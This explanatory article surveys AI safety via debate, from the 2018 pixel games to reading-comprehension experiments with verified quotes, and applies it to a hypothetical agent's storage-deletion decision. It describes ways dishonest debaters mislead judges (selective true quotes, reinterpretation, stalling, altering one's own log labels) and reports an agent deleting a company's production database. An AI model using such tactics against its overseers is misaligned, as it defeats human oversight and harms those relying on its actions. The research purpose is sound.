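# Verifiable evidence from an AI agent's private observations in debates over its actions

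## What debate is and what its judge cannot see

AI safety via debate, or simply debate, is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue for different answers or actions, and a judge who sees less than they do picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training systems on tasks too complicated for a human to assess directly. Most later experiments have used reading-comprehension questions, where everything in dispute is in a fixed text. But AI systems have begun to act on their own, running commands, editing files and booking flights. A dispute over such an action often depends on a private observation, something the acting system has seen and the judge has not.

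### How a debate runs

Both debaters receive a question or a proposed action, and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to prefer whoever "said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each learns to maximise its chance of winning. The debates serve mainly as training. Once a system has learned to debate well, its users can take its opening answer and skip the argument.

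Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. It stays short because it follows a single line of objections through the very large tree of possible arguments about holidays.

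Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a false story wherever the opponent attacks it, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm H that returns true or false. A judge working alone can compute H(q) for a question q. A judge who sees evidence x from one AI system can settle any question of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true". Adding an opponent extends this to questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where the first debater, Alice, wins only if some statement x survives every possible reply y. With polynomially many alternating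 turns, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the half he picked until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. For a range up to 2ⁿ, this takes about n rounds, whereas a direct count would have to examine 2ⁿ numbers.

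The prime-counting debate ends in a claim the judge can test without help. The holiday debate instead ends in a claim about how long it takes to get a passport, a fact about the world that the judge must already know, look up, or accept on a debater's word.

### The coin that nobody shows

Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty when they considered questions about things too large to show a judge, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet. Their solution lets each debater reveal small pieces, such as a region of the picture or part of a web page, provided that the revealed context "cannot be a lie". They give the example of a coin flip, where two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether the coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it.

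A false claim about a coin flip is as easy to maintain as a true one, because the flip has no surrounding details for an opponent to probe. The judge has only prior expectations and the debaters' manner to go on. By contrast, a debater who lies about a picture must explain away the colours and shapes around the disputed spot, and each explanation gives the opponent something new to attack. Later experiments were designed to meet the condition, for instance by using verified quotes, which software has matched word for word against a text hidden from the judge.

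Under the original proposal, the judge should also reward a debater who admits that a question has no clear answer and successfully argues the point. This helps with questions that are too hard for the debaters, but it helps less with the coin, since both debaters may know how it landed when the judge does not.

For systems that act, such as one operating a robot, Irving and colleagues propose one debate per action, because each action depends on what happened after the previous one. They left this case to future work. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues took it up in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a research agent is safe. In the version posted online by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the agent works inside an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time. Every action gets its own debate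 on a question like "is this the right next action for answering this research question?", and the developer periodically retrains the models on the results.

UK AISI lists what counts as an "action" among its open problems. An action could be a single command or a whole experiment, and the number of debates depends heavily on the choice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work over long periods, notes that reviewing every action before it executes is impossible during long unattended runs. Debates held afterwards can still supply a training signal, but they cannot undo harm such as a deleted file. The institute therefore limits its argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

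### Agents, harnesses and logs

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a system built on a language model that receives a high-level goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan. People check on an agent far less often than it acts, so an early mistake can shape many later steps before anyone notices.

The model only produces text. To act, it emits a tool call, which *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) defines as a structured request consisting of a tool's name and its arguments. The harness, the software that runs the agent, reads the request, carries it out and returns the result. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the harness also selects which observations reach the model and converts raw terminal output, screenshots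 and other signals into a form the model can use.

An agent log records an agent's tool calls and their results. It differs from the agent's own account of what it did, and both differ from the environment state, which is the actual condition of the files, accounts or machines the agent acts on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked". The booking succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database.

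Logs also have weaknesses. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) notes that a harness may fail to dispatch a command the model requested, or may return only part of the output. The project therefore records what the harness did separately from what the model requested and received. Even a perfect log contains only the results of the calls the agent chose to make.

The hidden passage in a reading-comprehension debate exists before the debate begins and does not change, so software can check a quotation against it at any time. An agent's observations instead arrive one after another, and each describes a moment that may already have passed. Some of what the agent observes results from its own actions. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had deleted files, and an AI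 judge inspecting the environment afterwards could not tell whether the files had been deleted or had never existed. Repeating an observation may not help either. Anthropic notes that agents behave differently from one run to the next and that the reference material they consult keeps changing, so two honest observations of the same thing can disagree.

### An invented example: the storage volume

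Suppose a company asks an AI agent to reduce its cloud bill. The agent runs a command that lists the company's storage volumes and the services attached to each. One large volume has no service attached, and the agent proposes to delete it. An opposing debater objects that a nightly job attaches the volume at two in the morning, writes the day's records to it and detaches it. The judge has to decide whether the deletion goes ahead but cannot log in to the company's account.

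The judge needs answers to four questions.

1. Is the listing genuine? Evidence is genuine when it really is what the named source returned. The agent could have written a plausible listing into its argument without running the command, or changed one line of a real one. The opponent can allege this, but a bare allegation puts the judge back in front of the hidden coin. A log that the harness wrote and the agent could not edit would help, as would a signed record, meaning a tool result with a cryptographic signature that shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it.

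2. Is the evidence complete? Evidence is complete when it leaves out nothing that would change the verdict. The agent may have listed the scheduled jobs as well, seen the nightly one and shown the judge only the volumes. An opponent who can read the same log is useful here, because it can produce the missing line. It cannot do so if the agent never looked at the schedule, since the line is then nowhere in the log.

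3. Was the listing true of the environment? The tool might have returned an old cached copy or queried the wrong account. Someone might have attached a service a minute later. A signature on an outdated listing is still a valid signature.

4. Does the listing bear on the choice? An accurate listing from three in the afternoon fits both debaters' stories. It answers the question of what is attached now, while the decision depends on whether anyone needs the data.

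The opponent's claim needs the same scrutiny, because the opponent may have seen a real schedule entry for a job that somebody switched off last month.

Research on monitoring agents suggests that the later questions are as difficult as the first. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI monitors can find the decisions in an agent's work that a user should confirm. The evidence for such decisions is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files, so a debater can easily omit some of it without the judge noticing. One example in the paper resembles the invented case: an agent tidying up after a session risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. No tool result alone could settle that dispute, because the answer depends on what the user asked for.

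On the third question, Setia and colleagues compared an AI judge that read only the agent's log and final message with one that could only inspect the environment. Of the 127 real harms on which both judges gave a verdict, both caught 66, only the judge inspecting the environment caught 33, only the judge reading the log caught 10, and neither caught 18. A judge that sees only log extracts would therefore miss some harms even if every extract were genuine.

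Debaters can also mislead a judge without saying anything false, by selecting what to report. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a protocol can make debaters report accurately and reach the correct verdict, yet leave them free to choose what else the judge learns and how the judge interprets it.

A real deletion in April 2026 shows how little time there may be for any of this. Jeremy Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in one call to its infrastructure provider, Railway. The call took nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane put much of the blame on the surrounding systems. Railway's interface let a single call erase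 a volume without confirmation, and the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A fact like the location of the backups would change a verdict on a deletion, but a listing of attached services would not include it.

### What experiments have tested so far

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had debaters argue over an agent's actions before a judge who relied on checked extracts from the agent's log, though several come close.

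In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on programming and logic problems. An AI system proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally, by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, and made almost no difference in the other two. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer, so the debates didn't involve private observations. The researchers name debates over the long records of coding agents as a next step.

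In one of their failures, a critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge could see the program, but it wrongly asserted that the code handled zero as a special case and rejected the objection with high confidence. Checkable evidence, such as log extracts, would be of little use to a judge that behaved like this.

Other work has some of the necessary parts, but not all. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), debaters argue over errors in a model's response and can use verified quotes, but the quotes come from the wording of the task. *No Action Without a NOD* (2026) concerns actions, but its "debate" condition has no argument between opponents and no checked extracts. A judge reads the conversation and chooses among three possible next steps for a customer-service agent. In *Knowing When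 to Intervene* (2026), a reviewer approves or replaces an agent's tool calls on a simulated phone before they run. Much like the judge in the storage example, the reviewer cannot see the phone's hidden state, but it hears from no opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models through debate on mathematics problems, and no participant may use tools.

The evidence on debates over agents' actions is therefore indirect, and comes from cases in which a judge depended on something another party had seen, such as an image, a story or the output of a tool. Each case needs to be compared with the storage volume example, because a safeguard that guarantees that a quotation from a story is genuine may leave the other three questions about a listing unanswered.

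## Image debates in which the judge sees a few pixels

In 2018, language models could not yet hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues tested their idea on pictures. Two players saw the whole picture, and the judge saw almost none of it. Pictures meet the condition that a hidden coin flip fails, because a revealed pixel is always accurate. They are also an easy case of private observation, since the picture is hidden from the judge but equally visible to both players.

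### The digit game

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits in white on black. The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to name a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels, which are pixels that contain part of the pen stroke. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 48.2% of the time when given four.

Irving and colleagues assigned one player to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, reasoning that if the honest player beats every liar, a system trained to play well will end up honest. The players took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until the judge had six, or four in the shorter version. They could not speak or falsify a pixel. The judge then compared its scores for the two claimed digits and ignored the other eight.

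Both players chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search rather than a trained model. This method tries out many continuations (here 10,000 per move) and favours moves that tend to lead to a win. The search could query the judge directly, so each player had access to the judge's output for any set of pixels.

Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The table shows how often the judge guessed correctly, averaged over both orders of play.

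| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge does much better with pixels chosen in a debate than with random pixels, even though half of the debate pixels come from a player trying to mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that a picture is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. In one of their games, the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit either digit. The honest player responds with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink.

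### Committing to a claim in advance

A liar who has not named a digit can steer the judge towards a 3, then switch to an 8 once the honest player's pixels have ruled out the 3. In a six-pixel debate, the honest player has only three moves to rule out nine wrong digits. Once the liar has committed to a digit, the honest player needs to rule out only that digit.

The liar could still choose which false digit to claim. For each picture, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the picture as a win for the liar if it won any of them. Picking the best of nine noisy results overstates the liar's success, so they averaged three runs of each game. Without the averaging, the honest player's score with six pixels fell only slightly, to 87.7%.

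A claim that an image shows a particular digit is precise, but most sentences leave some room for interpretation. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that people held at OpenAI in late 2019, mostly over physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. When the rules tied them to a specific claim, they reinterpreted its wording. For example, a debater might falsely claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged on the lower range, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if challenged on the upper range, 5 and 7. Each answer is defensible if "between" includes the endpoints, but the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice.

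Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, in which a debater may question several copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with one another. A liar must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest side something fixed to attack, or risk contradictory answers. Cross-examination would also help in the dispute over the storage volume. When an agent says that nothing "uses" the volume, it could mean that nothing is attached to it now, or that nobody has needed its data for a year.

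Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that made debaters rely on understanding and not on observation alone. A puzzle about slinky springs caused trouble because videos clearly showed what happened, but the debaters could not find a compelling explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater can offer only empirical evidence. Much of what an agent reports is of that kind, such as whether a volume has a service attached.

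### Why the lies were eights and nines

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits. The lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

Most of the ink in a 5 would also fit an 8. The blank space where an 8 would have another stroke shows that the digit isn't an 8, but the rules let players reveal only nonzero pixels. Irving and colleagues think the pattern is probably an artifact of that rule, since an honest player allowed to reveal black pixels could refute the claim of an 8 by showing one where an 8 would be white.

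The agent that wants to delete the storage volume faces the same difficulty, because it has to show that no service, job or person needs the data. Log extracts that list what exists cannot show this, however many the judge sees. The closest equivalent to a black pixel would be an empty search result, such as a search of the job schedule for the volume's name that returned nothing. This is weaker evidence than a black pixel, which settles what is at that spot in the picture, because the search covers only one schedule and a job may refer to the volume under another name.

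### One pixel and the threat of checking

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Two human debaters see a photograph that the human judge cannot see. The debaters can say anything, including lies, and can draw rectangles that the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel per debate, and the website guarantees that this pixel is genuine.

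In one example, the photograph shows a cat. Alice says it is a cat and points to a small rectangle, claiming that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, can't concede the eye, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel that Bob can't plausibly explain, and Alice reveals it.

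One pixel is enough because the players rarely need to reveal it. Alice can tell the judge what colour a pixel is. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. By not revealing it, he in effect admits that she is right. She can therefore describe hundreds of pixels in words, and the judge can believe every description that Bob doesn't challenge. The evidence for the game is informal. Irving and colleagues played it among themselves and found that the honest side tended to win. To be fair to the liar, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because inventing a detailed lie is hard.

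Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little a judge has to read when this threat is effective. They treat the question as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that computes the answer from the input. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits, which give Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. They also prove that, for every problem efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

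Bob can find the faulty gate because he has the same input as Alice and can redo her calculation. The judge can read any bit of the input directly, so Alice gains nothing by misreporting it.

Suppose Bob has seen only the left half of the photograph, and Alice makes twenty claims about pixels in the right half, one of them false. If Bob had seen the whole photograph, he would use his pixel to expose the false claim. Instead he has to guess, and he has a one in twenty chance of catching the lie. His silence about the other claims no longer means he accepts them, since he would be silent whether or not they were true, but a judge who doesn't know which half he saw will take it for agreement. The guarantee that pixels are genuine therefore protects the judge only when the opponent knows which pixel to ask for.

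*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested debates in which nobody could reveal a pixel. Pairs of vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, debated questions about an image before a text-only judge. The judge read a description of the image from each debater and two rounds of argument, and could verify none of it. The models debated only questions on which they disagreed. On those questions, the weakest of the four models was right 30.7% of the time on its own. The judge was right 46.5% of the time when that model argued alone, a setup called consultancy, and 59.3% when it faced an opponent. For the strongest model, the three figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%.

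These gains are real and came without any checked evidence, but each model was defending the answer it believed. The judge had to sort out honest mistakes, many of them on problems that also required reasoning. If a debater has instead been told to lie about the colour of one object, the judge may have two equally coherent descriptions and no way to choose between them.

### Kovařík and Carey's model

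Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turn the pixel game into a formal model called feature debate. A world w is a list of features w₁, w₂, and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole world and give answers a₁ and a₂. They then take turns revealing features, N each. The judge starts with correct prior probabilities over possible worlds, updates on each revealed feature, and ends with an estimate f̂, the expected value of f given what it has seen. The first debater's reward is

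|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second debater's is the negative of that, so the answer closer to the judge's estimate wins.

Kovařík and Carey's model leaves out lies about features because they assume that the threat of a check deters debaters from telling them. The opponent could point to a lie, and the judge, who can check one feature per debate, would then test and penalise it.

The judge reaches the right answer whenever f depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the other can't then change the judge's answer. If f depends on N + 1 features, the worst-case error can be as large as possible, and for some questions the average error is one half.

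Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose the debate is over whether K features all equal 1, and they do. The honest debater must reveal all K, while the liar can simply decline to reveal any. "Is it safe to delete this volume?" has this form, since safety requires that no service is attached, no job is scheduled, nobody is obliged to keep the data, and so on. Defending a safe deletion means establishing every condition, whereas opposing an unsafe one takes only a single failed condition. A doubtful judge with little time will therefore tend to block some safe deletions, which is usually less harmful than allowing an unsafe one.

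On other questions, the judge stays undecided or keeps switching sides until the end. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal 1, and each is as likely to be 1 as 0, the judge learns nothing about the answer until the last relevant feature is revealed. If the judge expects most features to be 0, each revealed 1 reverses a confident verdict, so whoever speaks last wins.

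A dishonest debater can also stall. It reveals a feature that looks like a fatal problem, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the feature that fixes it. With enough of these pairs, the honest debater runs out of turns. An opponent in the storage dispute could stall with genuine log lines by producing one old schedule entry after another, leaving the agent to show that somebody had switched each one off. The judge in the model is especially vulnerable to this kind of selection because it treats the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them.

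Kovařík and Carey suggest a rough test. If reversing the order of speakers makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from reliable. The MNIST results fit this. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 67.4% of games when moving first and 81.5% when moving second. With commitment, it won 87.4% and 90.4%, respectively.

In the model, debates go better when each feature is independent evidence about the answer. Each revealed feature then adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour), so both debaters play their strongest items. Any remaining error comes from evidence that neither had time to reveal. If they play their strongest items first, the judge can stop early, once the losing side has too few turns left to catch up. But lines in an agent log are often far from independent. For example, two listings of attached services taken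 an hour apart will both miss the same nightly job.

Kovařík and Carey list a possible extension in which each debater receives its own imperfect observation of w. They note that this is particularly relevant to questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant someone would enjoy, but they prove nothing about it. The extension would weaken their reason for ignoring lies, since a debater could safely misreport a feature that the other had not seen. Debate with full information on both sides resembles chess, which is comparatively easy to analyse, but private observations would make it more like poker, where bluffing can be part of the best strategy.

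### Stronger players and trained judges

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels, so it did not show whether one player without an opponent would have done as well. Later experiments tested this on MNIST digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, both in their ordinary form and processed to remove the simplest statistical cues. The judge saw four of the 36 cells that made up each picture. In consultancy, a single player announced what the picture showed and chose all four cells, while in debate an opponent chose two of them.

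The experiments varied the players' strength with quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from its best few options instead of always taking the best one. Picking from all the options gives random play, and picking only the best gives perfect play.

Stronger consultants gave worse answers to the first judge, which had trained only on random cells, because they found rare combinations of cells that fooled it. As consultants went from random to perfect play, the share of correct announcements fell by 3 percentage points on ordinary digits and by 23 on the processed ones. In debate, the share stayed roughly steady. With perfect players, debate beat consultancy on all six sets of pictures, by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

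However, debate beat a method with no skilled players, which averaged the judge's verdict over every possible choice of four cells, by at most 2.9 points. Its lead over consultancy also disappeared once the experimenters trained the judge on the evidence that the players produced. On ordinary digits, with a judge that could see the announced answer, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the first player from exploiting the untrained judge's blind spots.

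The experiments also showed a drawback to committing to an answer in advance. Under one scoring rule, both players named a digit at the start and could name the same one, as the original proposal allows. They often did, and then neither had any reason to reveal informative cells. A judge that saw only the cells was right about 58% of the time, roughly as often as if the cells had been chosen at random. The experimenters suggest having the second player name its answer only after all the cells are visible.

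Digits may be an unusually favourable case for averaging, since almost any few pixels of a digit carry some information about it. Four random lines from an agent's log would seldom mention the storage volume, so someone has to choose which lines the judge sees. An opponent who has read the same log could matter more here than the opponent did with the digits.

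## Reading-comprehension debates with verified quotes

To let debaters argue in ordinary language, researchers replaced the hidden picture with a hidden story. The judge still sees almost none of it, and debaters reveal short quotations instead of pixels. The main results date from 2022 to 2024 and come from models that are now several generations old. Their accuracy figures are out of date, but the experiments are still useful for seeing what checked evidence adds to a debate and where it falls short.

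### The hidden story and the quote tool

The stories come from QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each question's writer read the whole text and supplied four possible answers. Other people then tried the questions, some with unlimited reading time and some with only 45 seconds. Debate experiments mostly use the hard questions, which the untimed readers got right and most of the timed readers got wrong.

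They also mostly use science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, because a judge can't guess from general knowledge what happens in an obscure story from the 1950s. A typical story is about 5,000 words long. The debate usually concerns two of the four answers, the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most plausible. Each debater can read the whole story and argues for one of the two answers. The judge can read only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write.

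The quote tool in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) checks any words that a debater tags as coming from the story. It strips the punctuation from both the quotation and the story, converts them to lower case and searches for the quotation in the story. It labels an exact match "verified" and anything else "unverified", including a real sentence with one word changed. Judges are told to trust only verified quotes, which human judges see highlighted in green.

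The tool checks only that the quoted words occur in the story in the same order, not who speaks them or what surrounds them. In one of the stories, the narrator, Corrigan, meets a man called Ildwar Gorb, who claims to come from another planet. Corrigan suspects that Gorb is an Earthman who wants a job, and remarks, "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." Suppose a debater claims that Corrigan admires Gorb and quotes only "I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." The tool would verify this quote because every word matches, and the judge would learn about the first half of the sentence only if the opponent quoted it. Since the tool ignores punctuation, it would also verify a character's question that a debater presented as a statement.

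### From short debates to longer ones

The first debates on QuALITY questions did not help readers answer them. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), skilled people wrote arguments for the competing answers, with pointers to key quotes in the text. Readers with little time were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. A follow-up in the same year gave each side a second turn to rebut the other, which did not help either.

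Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, suggest several reasons. Parrish's judges had 90 seconds with the story itself, and may have learned more by skimming it than by reading the arguments. The debaters knew the exchange would end after one or two turns, so they had less to fear from a rebuttal. The judges also couldn't ask the debaters questions.

Michael and colleagues changed all of this. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotes. The judge kept reporting a probability for each answer, and the final report earned a score of

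log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who asks for two more rounds and ends up 90% sure of the correct answer scores about −0.25, but one who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. The formula therefore rewards honest uncertainty and discourages the judge from drawing out the debate until most of the story is on the table.

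In the consultancy condition, the consultant was assigned the correct answer half the time and had twice as much space per turn. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%.

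Judges saw less of the story in debates than with a consultant, but still did better. One consultant quoted more new text per round than two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants need the extra quotes because judges have no other reason to believe them, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent, who has read the same story, fails to refute it. Unchallenged descriptions of pixels gained credibility in the same way in the cat-and-dog game.

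In the same experiment, debate did no better than consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 used its evidence poorly, as 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, but dishonest GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time. Judges were even right more often when GPT-4 consultants argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

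### More persuasive models

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by making them more persuasive. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen candidate arguments, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. This selection never used the correct answer. Debates ran for three rounds. A 900-word cap on each transcript kept either method from winning by length, since model judges tend to favour longer arguments.

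Twenty-one people judged the debates and consultancies, giving 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Khan and colleagues also used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo reached 92.5% when it could read the whole story, so debate closed more than half of the gap between knowing nothing about the story and reading all of it. Consultancy barely helped the model judge. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with them would have scored 50%.

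Khan and colleagues compared many debaters of differing skill. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the improvement helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. More persuasive consultants, however, led judges to make more mistakes. Stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotes.

Khan and colleagues also found that discarding verdicts in which the human judge was less than 75% confident raised accuracy to 94% while keeping 65% of the questions. A similar rule would suit the dispute over the storage volume, where the company could block the deletion whenever the judge was unsure.

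One explanation Michael and colleagues gave for their success was that the judge could question the debaters. However, Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. The judge's questions therefore seem to add little when two informed parties are already competing to raise the important points.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate may work less well with models that are willing and able to deceive. Developers had trained the models in their experiments to be honest, and debaters assigned to the wrong answer sometimes conceded. Khan and colleagues worked to reduce this, partly by choosing tempting wrong answers. A small replication by Fleming, using little computing power and debaters that had not been selected for persuasiveness, also found that debate could help.

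### What the quotes contribute

Khan and colleagues tested the quote tool by comparing three versions of the debate. In one version the debaters could only argue, in another they could only quote, and in the standard version they could do both. GPT-4-Turbo served as debater, consultant and judge throughout.

Accuracy was lower with arguments alone than in the standard version, in both debate and consultancy. A debater without the tool can invent a story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who has never seen the real story has no way to find out. The hidden coin flip has the same problem, although here the invented story at least has details an opponent can attack.

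The judge was most accurate when shown quotes alone. Adding prose lowered accuracy because it helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the prose anyway because people find an argument easier to follow than a list of quotes. The result suggests that these stories contain better quotes for the correct answer than for its rival, much as a picture of a 5 usually contains better pixels for arguing that it is a 5 than that it is a 6. Someone arguing for the rival answer needs prose to explain what a weak quote supposedly means.

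The test used only a model judge, so it doesn't show that people would also do better without the prose. But people do seem to rely on the quotes. In a survey of the human judges, 81% of respondents said they decided mostly based on quotes.

Early versions of the model judge ignored the labels showing whether a quote was verified. Khan and colleagues discovered this by editing finished transcripts on 150 questions, either removing the labels or changing one side's verified quotes to unverified ones, and asking for a new verdict. With the original instructions, accuracy hardly changed, which meant that the judge gave a fabricated quote as much weight as a real one. They then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels and stress their importance. After that, the judge did well when the wrong side's quotes were labeled unverified, and badly when the right side's were. Some model judges still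 occasionally believed unverified quotes.

The edited transcripts also suggest that once a judge relies on the labels, anyone who can alter them can change the verdict without changing the debate's text. This poses little risk in the story experiments, because the researchers run the checker and the debaters have no access to it. But an agent that can write to its own log could change which of its quotes are labeled as verified.

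### How judges went wrong

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study gave 161 wrong verdicts, erring in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. For each mistake, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and recorded what contributed to it. The table gives the main causes as shares of the wrong verdicts. A verdict can have several causes.

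| Cause | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 74% | – |
| Correct side chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| Correct answer was hard to show by quotation | 5% | 26% |
| Correct side did not respond adequately to the opponent | – | 26% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Correct answer depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 4% | 14% |

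Fake quotes were rarely a cause of wrong verdicts. Unverified quotes from an honest consultant contributed to 3% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, and those from an honest debater contributed to none in debate. Nearly all the problems came from genuine quotes that were badly chosen or from quotes that nobody presented.

A consultant can mislead a judge with true quotes because it alone decides which ones the judge sees. A consultant arguing that Corrigan admires Gorb would quote the remark about cleverness and leave out the suspicion of a scam. If the judge asked whether Corrigan ever shows distrust, the consultant could offer another friendly-sounding quote or say that no such passage exists. An honest consultant would say the same if there were no such passage, so the judge learns very little from the denial. Michael and colleagues found the same problem with human consultants. In 52%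 of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes brought it out, but that approach depends entirely on the judge, who knows the least about the story.

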